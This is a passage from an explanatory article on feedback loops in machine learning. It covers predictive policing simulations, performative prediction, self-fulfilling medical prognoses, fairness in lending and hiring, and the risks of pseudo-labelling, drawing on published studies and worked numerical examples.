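Accurate reports from residents also eventually erase whatever bias the old records contained, because the starting numbers of balls do not appear in the equation. The loop itself still creates a fixed shortfall, like the stable but biased loop in the arithmetic example at the start.

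With equal weights, the areas with rates of 10% and 11% settle at 46.4% and 53.6% of patrols, close to the proportional 47.6% and 52.4%. Patrols therefore abandon area A completely only when there are no reports at all. Ensign and colleagues note that the loop does little harm when areas have similar crime rates. However, departments want a forecast because they expect crime rates to differ, so it is also of little use in such areas.

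### Discarding records to offset the patrols

The urn goes wrong because it counts a discovered incident in the same way however many patrols it took to find it. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. When an officer finds a crime in A, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and vice versa. On a given day,

P(new A record) = x · a · (1 − x)

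P(new B record) = (1 − x) · b · x

Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the current split.

Suppose that areas A and B have equal crime, that 90 out of 100 patrols go to A and the other 10 to B, and that one patrol in ten finds a crime. Officers then record nine crimes in A and one in B. The department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves an average of 0.9 records from each area. It could instead keep every record and give each one a weight that falls as the number of patrols in its area rises. Statisticians use this method for surveys with unequal sampling.

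Reported incidents don't need this filter, but they do need an adjustment in the urn model, because the area the officer visits contributes both discovered and reported incidents, while the other area contributes only reported ones. Ensign and colleagues therefore count reports from the unvisited area at full weight.

They tested the correction on three parts of Oakland. The two with the most drug records had 609 and 379, and a third, chosen at random, had seven. Estimated drug use was much closer across the three, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols matched drug use, the first area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the third. They ran the urn model 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days each, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed per day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When the model used only discovered incidents,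 the first area ended up with all the patrols in both pairings. When it used both discovered and reported incidents, the first area still got too many. The correction brought the shares close to the proportional values in every case.

The correction also worked on PredPol's algorithm, which Ensign and colleagues ran 300 times, simulating a year each time. The filter acts only on the records that go into the software, so they did not have to alter the software itself. The forecasts were still noisy with the filter, but they varied around the right shares, whereas without it they swung widely from run to run and did not settle there. Part of the remaining noise may come from the data the filter discards, which in the pairing that starts with 609 records against seven is initially about 98% of discovered incidents.

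A more serious limitation is the assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers in A search twice as many people per visit and find twice as many offences. The corrected urn will eventually send two-thirds of patrols to A, because the filter accounts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if discovery or reporting rates do not follow true crime rates.

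### Algorithms compared with human analysts

Departments that don't use an algorithm still have to decide where to send patrols, and their analysts often use the same records. Semsar and colleagues therefore simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare PredPol with two ordinary hot spot maps, which mark where past crimes cluster. One map used a month of records and the other used a year. They ran the simulation in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

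On average over the simulation, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. However, the gap in police shares grew fastest under the one-month map in five settings. In some settings the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. The simulation assumed that a crime had a 40% chance of being reported in every neighbourhood, so it left out any bias in residents' reporting.

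*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marking 20 squares where they should spend any spare time during their shifts. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from the division's own analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

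Adding up the paper's counts for the three divisions gives these shares of arrests among Black, Latino and white people:

| Arrests | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Whole division: Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Whole division: Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Whole division: white | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Inside the squares: Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Inside the squares: Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
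| Inside the squares: white | 11.8% | 9.8% |

The shares hardly differ across whole divisions, but only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the squares, so a considerable change there could go unnoticed in the totals. Inside the squares, the Black share was seven points higher on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues found that chance could easily explain the differences there once they allowed for differences between divisions (p = 0.40). But with only 169 arrests on analyst days and 326 on algorithm days, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so a sizeable increase remains possible.

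The algorithm's squares had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' squares, and also about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in the third. Defenders of the software see this as the result an accurate forecast should produce. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored such a forecast for fear of bias. They disclose in the published version that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol and were directors.

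The trial could not have detected a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, so the division's accumulating records were available for both. If patrols had distorted those records over several months, the distortion could have affected both maps and left no difference between them. The trial also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest, and it did not test whether the arrests under either map were fair.

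### Whether patrols raise or lower the count

Real patrols may deter crime and so prevent some records, whereas patrols in the urn model can only add them. Jabri could measure the net effect because the jurisdiction she studied changed PredPol's settings in November 2019. Officers began to receive squares based on a longer list of crimes, but the software kept calculating the old squares in the background. The old squares served as a comparison group with similar predicted risk but no instruction to patrol.

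Directing patrols to a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or nearly 30%, with no sign that the crime had moved to neighboring squares. It also raised calls about gunfire by a little over 0.5 per 1,000, an increase roughly equal to the average number for such squares. Jabri suggests that officers may have heard the shots, or that residents were more willing to report them with police nearby.

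This installation trained on gunfire calls as well as serious crimes such as robbery and car theft, so both results affect the loop. More gunfire calls would raise the next forecast, and fewer robberies would lower it. The drop was several times larger than the rise, so the patrols probably made the loop a balancing one overall. Jabri concludes that the loop's direction depends on which crimes the forecast includes. A balancing loop can still mislead, because a successful patrol makes a square look safer than it would be without police.

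She also found weaker evidence that patrols increased traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves. She estimated that the patrols increased arrests of Black people relative to arrests of white people for both traffic incidents and serious violence. For violence, this was because arrests of white people fell. She had no data on where officers went, so her estimates measure the effect of putting a square on the map.

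Patrols do not always produce many new records. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) mentions a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which officers carried out 20,000 hot spot patrols and made four arrests. Serious violent crime in the hot spots fell by 24% to 34%, but a model would have had almost nothing to learn from those arrests.

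### When victims do not report

The makers of PredPol and HunchLab, another forecasting system, told critics that their systems relied on victims' reports, not arrests. Akpinar and colleagues examined whether such reports are a fair sample of crime. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, on whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18% had been victims, but only 13% of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it. The police would therefore hear from about 2.3% of people in Usaquén and 3.6% in Kennedy, although crime was more common in Usaquén.

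Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones and fitted a model like PredPol's to the rest. Each day they marked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots. The model predicted 20% as many hot spots as the true number in Usaquén and 126% as many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime counts gave similar results, so the errors came from the data and not from PredPol's formula.

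If the police knew each district's reporting rate, they could divide the forecast by it. Akpinar and colleagues tried this and got roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. The adjustment raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, while the number of missing reports varies from square to square. Correcting for that variation would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

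This simulation has no feedback, because patrols do not affect who reports a crime. The bias would persist through retraining without growing. It might grow if people in neglected areas stopped calling the police, since Lum and Isaac note that reporting depends partly on trust, but the Bogotá study did not test this. The urn correction would not help either, because it treats the reports as true.

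Poor or Black neighbourhoods do not necessarily report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Researchers have found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate. Under-reporting can therefore lead police to send either too many or too few patrols to a minority neighbourhood.

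### Records that the police distort

Even when a victim reports a crime, an officer decides how to classify it. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Brantingham in which officers wrongly upgraded or downgraded crimes. Upgrading noticeably affected the forecasting model once it added 10% more crimes, while downgrading had a noticeable effect only when it was substantial. Akpinar and colleagues report that police have also discouraged victims from filing complaints so that serious crime would look rarer.

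A New York University study by Richardson and colleagues examined police departments with a history of unlawful practices. Criminal Legal News, in *NYU Study Shows Predictive Policing Systems Promote Bad Data, Bad Policing*, lists the study's three cases as Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona, all under some form of investigation or court monitoring. Richardson and colleagues call such departments' records "dirty data" and warn that forecasts based on them could repeat the same abuses.

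Richardson and colleagues mostly discuss systems that forecast which people will be involved in crime. Akpinar and colleagues point to one example of forecasting places. In Maricopa County, biased policing of Latino residents may have affected the data used by a PredPol system in Mesa and a different system in Glendale. Secrecy about the training data made it hard for Richardson and colleagues to reach a firm conclusion. Their study gives good reason to distrust the records, but it does not show that an unlawful arrest changed a model's predictions and thereby influenced a later patrol.

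The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined forecasts that PredPol had sent to police. The software was more likely to predict crime in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with fewer white residents. This evidence is much closer to practice than the Oakland simulation, but The Markup could not establish whether officers had followed the forecasts. The forecasts alone also cannot show how far the differences between neighbourhoods came from crime, reporting or earlier policing.

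### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. In a July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the R Street Institute nevertheless sees promise in predictive policing if departments test it properly. The evidence that it prevents crime is mixed. The institute notes that a randomised trial of another predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

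Less than 1% of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right, according to The Markup (2023). Serious crime is rare in any 500-foot square during a single shift, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that the predictions were bad. In Jabri's data, PredPol squares had about nine serious crimes per 1,000 squares per shift, which is also just under 1%, and patrols there still made a difference. A fairer test would compare the chosen squares with others nearby.

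Slides in the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), list other place-based systems as still in operation, including ResourceRouter and risk terrain modelling. ResourceRouter, a product of the American company SoundThinking, combines crime incidents with non-crime data. Risk terrain modelling maps features of a place that may attract crime, and the slides give a public safety group in Newark, New Jersey, as an example.

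Such extra data may improve a forecast, but they do not remove the loop on their own. They add features, but the label is usually still a recorded crime, and patrols can affect whether a crime is recorded.

Some larger software packages now include forecasting too. Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, reports that Palantir has marketed the latest version of its Gotham data platform to police as able to pinpoint potential crime locations. In Britain, Jarvis (2026), in *The New Standard of Predictive Policing*, advertises a Telefónica Tech tool that helps police identify hot spots, and lists crime records, incident reports and intelligence among the data that forces hold. These sales claims show what police can buy, but not how many forces use it. They also don't show how much of the training data comes from crimes that officers discover themselves. In the urn model, that share determines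 whether the result is a small shortfall or a runaway loop.

At the National Academies workshop, Renée Cummings observed that the risks are low if a forecast leads to better lighting or a cleaned-up park, and high if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. The response also affects the training data, because searches can lead to new arrest records, while better lighting may deter burglars without adding any.

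## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

In the squares that Jabri studied, patrols deterred some of the crimes that the forecast had predicted. This is outcome feedback, in which someone acts on a prediction and the action changes the predicted event. An organisation affected by outcome feedback can have a true outcome for every case, unlike a bank, which has no repayment record for the applicants it refuses. But each outcome partly reflects the action taken in response to the prediction.

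### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. ECMO is costly and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, the hospital denies ECMO to such patients, and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. Better machines may meanwhile have improved these patients' chances of surviving with ECMO, but the hospital can't notice because none of them gets it.

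The new figure is right for patients without ECMO. The mistake is to treat it as their chance of survival with ECMO.

Doctors' predictions can have the same effect. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* notes that the most common cause of death among these patients is the withdrawal of life support after a prediction of poor neurological recovery. If the prediction was wrong, it still looks correct because the patient died. It isn't clear how often this happens. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that one hospital followed patients kept on life support despite a poor prognosis and found no unexpected late recoveries. This is reassuring about that hospital's protocol, which usually required at least seven days of observation, but these patients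 may have differed from those whose life support was withdrawn.

A prediction can also defeat itself by prompting action that prevents the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients on a ward who share a certain pattern in their pulse and breathing. Without treatment, 80 of them would deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100, and only 20 do. The treatment has spared 60 people, but the new records show a 20% risk for patients with these warning signs, and the next model trained on those records predicts the same low risk. If the ward treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, the next 100 get no treatment and 80 deteriorate.

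*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem for risk scores in general. The old score prompted interventions that shaped the data. A new score fitted to those data is therefore miscalibrated once it replaces the old one, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often the event happens. On the ward, the new model predicts a 20% risk, but the actual rate is 80%.

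Ordinary medical care can hide a warning sign even before anyone deploys a model. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of bleeding, did no better than chance, while age did much better. Their explanation is that doctors can treat bleeding but cannot change a patient's age. The experiment was deliberately simple and did not isolate the effect of treatment, but it shows how a model chosen for its accuracy on past records could favour risks that nobody can reduce.

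### Retraining a model against its own effects

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that training cases come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. A different model leads to different actions and therefore to different data. Retraining then follows the rule

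θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here Z is a case with its features and outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. Each new model is the one that best fits the data produced under the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data produced under it gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

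ε < γ/β

The first quantity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The second, γ, measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards around the best model. When γ is large, a small shift in the data can't move the best model far. The third, β, limits how fast the slope of the penalty changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if the data respond weakly enough to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

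The ward with the 50% cut-off does not meet the condition, because a tiny change in predicted risk near 50% switches treatment on or off for everyone. If developers train each new model only on the latest patients, the predictions alternate between 80% and 20% forever from one model to the next.

Now suppose that the ward responds gradually and treats a share of these patients equal to their predicted risk, p. Untreated patients deteriorate 80% of the time and treated ones 20%, so the next prediction is

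0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p

Starting from 80%, the predictions go to 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and eventually settle at 50%. With squared error as the penalty, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.6.

At this stable point the model predicts that half the patients will deteriorate, and half do, so an audit of its predictions would find nothing wrong. But the figure is too low for untreated patients and too high for treated ones. It is also a poor guide to what the ward should do, because treating everyone would reduce deteriorations from 50 to 20 per 100 patients.

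Perdomo and colleagues also define *performative risk*, a model's average error on the data that result from its own use. They show that stable models come close to minimising it when the data respond weakly to the model and the penalty meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Even the model with the lowest performative risk may not be good for the people concerned. On the ward, a prediction of 50% minimises it, although 30 more patients in every 100 deteriorate than if everyone were treated.

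### Stable predictions that widen a gap

A prediction that a borrower will default can be self-fulfilling. A borrower who can spare $900 a month can repay a one-year loan of $10,000 at 8% interest, which costs about $870 a month. At 30%, the payments are about $975, and the same borrower defaults. If the bank charged 30% because its model predicted a default, the default appears to confirm the prediction.

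A coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows what retraining can do in such a case. In a lending version, 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay if the predictions had no effect. A better prediction brings a cheaper loan, so the repayment rate rises two points for every ten points the prediction is above 50%, and falls two points for every ten below. After the bank deploys a model that predicts 70% and 30%, the actual rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining widens the gap further until it levels off at 75% and 25%, where the predictions are exactly right but the gap has grown from 40 to 50 points. The model with the lowest performative risk would predict 83% and 17%, because pushing the groups further apart makes their behaviour easier to predict.

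A stable model can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. People can inflate their scores, but group A, with 70% of the population, has far more resources to do this than group B. Retraining raises the pass mark until it reaches 0.625. Members of group A can then add 0.125 to their scores, so all of the qualified members pass and none of the unqualified ones do. Members of group B can add less than 0.01, and the model wrongly rejects nearly a quarter of those who are qualified. Its accuracy is 100% for group A and 88% for group B. Further retraining doesn't help, because a lower pass mark would cause more errors in the larger group than it would correct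 in the smaller one.

Jin and colleagues found that some standard fairness methods, such as adding a penalty for unequal errors at every round, can prevent retraining from converging. They propose others that preserve stability.

### Clinicians who follow a model's mistakes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About 10% of the patients had died. In the simulation, a model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors who trust it give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the death enters the training data as a label that matches the prediction. The simulation assumes that a patient wrongly predicted to survive gets treatment and dies anyway, so that error changes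 no label.

The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. In a group of 1,000 patients, 900 of whom would have survived, that is 180 people. If doctors follow every prediction, the records show 280 deaths instead of 100, and almost two-thirds of those deaths result from the model's errors.

After each update, the simulation reset the cut-off to keep the false positive rate at 20% on the recorded data. A simplified calculation shows why this doesn't work. Suppose each new model ranks patients in the same order as the old one and developers use only the latest records. Of the 900 people who could have survived, 720 now count as survivors, so a 20% rate lets the model flag another 144 such patients in the next batch. The true false positive rate rises to 324 out of 900, or 36%, and then to 49% a round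 later, while the recorded rate stays at 20%.

In the study itself, correct labels from the original training data diluted the false ones, but the false positive rate on separate, correctly labelled patients still kept rising over 50 updates. AUC, the ranking measure used for Monedo's scorecard, remained stable because the model ranked the patients in nearly the same order. In another test, a model not updated after 1997 did worse than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated through the loop. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions.

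*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extended the simulations to neural networks and to data on income and credit risk. On the hospital data, network size made no clear difference when the initial false positive rate was 10%. At 20%, the larger networks deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression because they could fit the false labels more closely. On the income data, frequent updates did extra damage only if developers discarded old records when updating. The false labels could also make a deteriorating model appear to improve, because the labels agreed with its predictions.

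Both papers describe a worst case, since real doctors reject some predictions and some patients survive a wrong one. The simulations show how errors can grow through retraining, but not how fast they grow in any hospital.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A prediction can do harm even if it is accurate from the start. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people who would benefit most.

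Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow group and 50 in the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 70 and 20 survive. The new policy therefore reduces the number of survivors from 120 to 90. Meanwhile, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

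Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the previous treatment policy. In their simplest setting, a model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC means harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats only high-risk patients, a lower AUC means benefit, as on the ward where 60 patients avoided deterioration. They also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved outcomes in this setting, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients it didn't affect.

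### Evidence from deployed hospital models

Few hospitals have measured how much their own model alters its future training data. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) measured this for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

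Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. In the version closest to what they had observed, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. They estimated that the loop would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. This effect is much milder than the runaway errors in the earlier simulations, partly because most alerts did not change the outcome.

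They also tried leaving out flagged patients who did not deteriorate and found that this may help, but the correction is rough. On the ward described earlier, it would discard 80 of the 100 treated patients and leave only the 20 who deteriorated, so the warning signs would look more dangerous than they are.

An alert can also change outcomes in unintended ways. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. Doctors changed their treatment in both, but patients did no better. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

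### Loans that change the borrower

Some decisions affect not only the outcome in question but also how the same person looks to the next model. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with credit scores. A borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, a negative number, after default. If ρ is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the score on average by

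Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A loan then helps borrowers, on average, if their chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs that chance to be at least 80% to avoid losing money. People whose chance falls between these two figures would benefit from a loan, on average, but don't get one.

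In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20, the bank's most profitable choice | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.8 |
| 90 | −2.3 |

Lending more to a disadvantaged group raises its average score up to a point, after which further loans lower it. A rule that requires equal approval rates for two groups can therefore raise or lower the disadvantaged group's scores, depending on how many extra loans it leads to. Liu and colleagues prove that the same is true of a rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay. Under a mild assumption, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers the group's average score, though it may forgo many useful loans. If the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, fairness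 rules cause harm in fewer situations.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare lending rules after each has changed the population it serves. They find that a fairer rule can be better for both the lender and the borrowers, even if it looked more expensive on the original data. For fairness rules that never lower a group's approval rate, this can happen when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Their model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

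A lender and its borrowers do not always benefit together. If the lender measures success by the accuracy of its decisions, worsening prospects for borrowers can improve its results, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

### When people decide whether to gain skills

A hiring model can affect applicants years before they apply. Suppose a job pays $20,000 more than the alternative, and training raises someone's chance of getting it from 30% to 90%. The training is worth up to $12,000 to that person. If the selection rule for another group means that training raises their chance only from 10% to 50%, it is worth up to $8,000 to each of them. When training costs $10,000, the first group trains and the second does not. The employer's next dataset will then correctly show fewer qualified people in the second group.

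The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analysed this mechanism in 1993. A 2020 article from Microsoft Research describes a machine-learning version, in which an institution keeps updating its rule as people respond to it. In the article's example, a university sets its cut-off on the SAT, an American admissions test, at 1400. Qualified students from one group score above 1200, and those from another score above 1500. Students in the first group have less reason to invest in their education, since they could become qualified and still miss the cut-off. Fewer qualified applicants score between 1200 and 1500 the next year, so the university raises the cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

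Setting a separate cut-off for each group can backfire when no test identifies qualified people perfectly. A group that starts with few qualified members may then face a rule that keeps its qualification rate low, whereas a joint rule would have raised it. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified helped the disadvantaged group in the model whether or not a perfect test existed. Liu and colleagues cite another theoretical study, by Hu and Chen, in which equal hiring rates in a temporary job market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one. Both studies model people as making rational choices, and the size of these effects in a real labour market would depend on how much applicants know about the rule and how strongly they respond to it.

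### Why more records do not reveal the alternative

Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. A hospital can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient. If it treats everyone the model flags, it never observes Y₀ for those patients.

Suppose again that 20 out of 100 flagged patients deteriorate after treatment. The treatment may have kept 60 others from deteriorating, or it may have been useless and the warning signs fairly harmless. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right, just as more loans on the same terms would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. This problem is harder to notice than selective labels, which leave visible gaps in the data, because here every row contains a real outcome and the file looks complete.

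When doctors ignore an alert, they leave some untreated cases for comparison, but they usually have a reason for ignoring it. If they ignore it because the patient looks well, the untreated group will be healthier than the treated one, and treatment will look less useful than it is. Recording the treatment as another feature doesn't solve this. Logan Ellis and colleagues point out that adding blood transfusions to their haemoglobin model would cause the same problem, since doctors give transfusions to patients who appear to need them.

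*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That requires enough cases in which doctors had no prediction or continued treatment despite a predicted poor outcome. A hospital that always follows its model has no such cases unless it creates some, for example by withholding predictions at random.

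## When a model's outputs are reused as labels

Unlike loans, photographs don't come with an outcome, so someone has to label them, and paying people to label millions of pictures is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a model to label some of them. They train it on a small set of examples with human labels and run it on a much larger unlabeled set. They then train on both sets together, treating the model's labels, called pseudo-labels, as correct answers. Researchers call this method semi-supervised learning. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, by Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, describes a family of such techniques, and companies use related ones to label recorded road scenes.

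Pseudo-labels can also enter a dataset by accident. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of people who let software tag their photos before posting them online. When developers collect tagged photos from the web to train the next version, they pick up the old version's tags along with the human ones. Developers of machine translation and speech recognition have run into this problem. Something similar happens when clinicians copy a model's answer into a patient's record.

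A wrong pseudo-label doesn't change the thing it describes, so anyone can look at a mislabelled photo again and correct it, although it's hard to know which photos to check. By contrast, a bank that refuses a loan applicant can't find out later whether they would have repaid.

### Training on wrong answers

A model can learn from its own predictions. For example, a model that recognises ordinary trucks can correctly label thousands of new truck pictures, and some of these will show trucks from angles that the original examples lacked.

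Wrong predictions become training examples too. Suppose a model gives a picture of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog. If developers record the label as "cat", further training pushes the probability of "cat" towards 100%, making the model more confident in its mistake. Developers can instead record the 60:40 split, known as a soft label. This largely prevents the increase in confidence, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

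Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared a simple version of pseudo-labelling with training on human labels alone. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With 4,000 human labels, the error rate was 11.4% with pseudo-labelling and 19.3% without it. With 500 human labels, it was 52.4% with pseudo-labelling and 43.6% without it. The comparison is rough because the networks trained on human labels alone had extra safeguards against overfitting, but it suggests that pseudo-labels help a reasonably good model and can harm a poor one.

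Part of the problem was that the pseudo-labels far outnumbered the human ones. The network learned from 100 pictures at a time, and with 500 human labels, only about one picture in each batch had a human label. Arazo and colleagues raised this to at least 16. They also trained on blends of two pictures with correspondingly blended labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident. Together, these changes cut the error rate from 52.4% to 13.7% without any more human labels. The same changes worked less well on another type of network, which still got 29.5% wrong until the researchers added further safeguards.

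### Groups that gain less from pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labels are more accurate for groups that the first model already handles well. Suppose the model supplies 90% of each group's training labels, and the other 10% are correct. If 5% of the model's labels for group A and 40% of its labels for group B are wrong, then 4.5% of all group A's training labels will be wrong, compared with 36% of group B's.

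Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, prove an upper limit on the error after semi-supervised learning. One term in it is this share of wrong labels, and another shrinks as the number of examples grows. A group can therefore gain if the extra examples help more than the wrong labels hurt, and lose if they don't. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues define a *benefit ratio* for each group:

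benefit ratio = (a_semi − a_baseline) / (a_ideal − a_baseline)

Here a_baseline is the group's accuracy when the model trains only on the human labels, a_semi is its accuracy after pseudo-labels are added, and a_ideal is what its accuracy would be if people had labelled everything. A ratio of 1 means the pseudo-labels were as useful as human labels, and a negative ratio means they lowered the group's accuracy.

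For example, pseudo-labels might raise group A's accuracy from 90% to 94% when human labels would have raised it to 95%, a ratio of 0.8. They might lower group B's accuracy from 60% to 57% when human labels would have raised it to 90%, a ratio of −0.1. If the groups are equal in size, average accuracy rises from 75% to 75.5%, and a developer who looks only at the average will conclude that the pseudo-labels helped.

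In one of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the model started with 25 human labels for each class. Its accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When some classes had only 12 human labels, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

Zhu and colleagues found similar differences in a higher-stakes task, detecting toxic online comments. With 400 human labels, the benefit ratio was 29% for harmless comments that mentioned white people, −8% for those that mentioned Black people and −14% for those that mentioned Latino people. Lower accuracy on harmless comments means the model wrongly flags more of them as toxic. But the ratio for toxic comments that mentioned white people was −10%, so the pattern didn't always favour them. After the researchers balanced the groups and doubled the number of human labels, all eight ratios were positive, ranging from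 4% to 25%.

### Two-thirds nurses

The studies by Arazo and Zhu concern a single training project. Taori and Hashimoto study what happens over many versions, starting with an example in which the model does exactly what its developers want.

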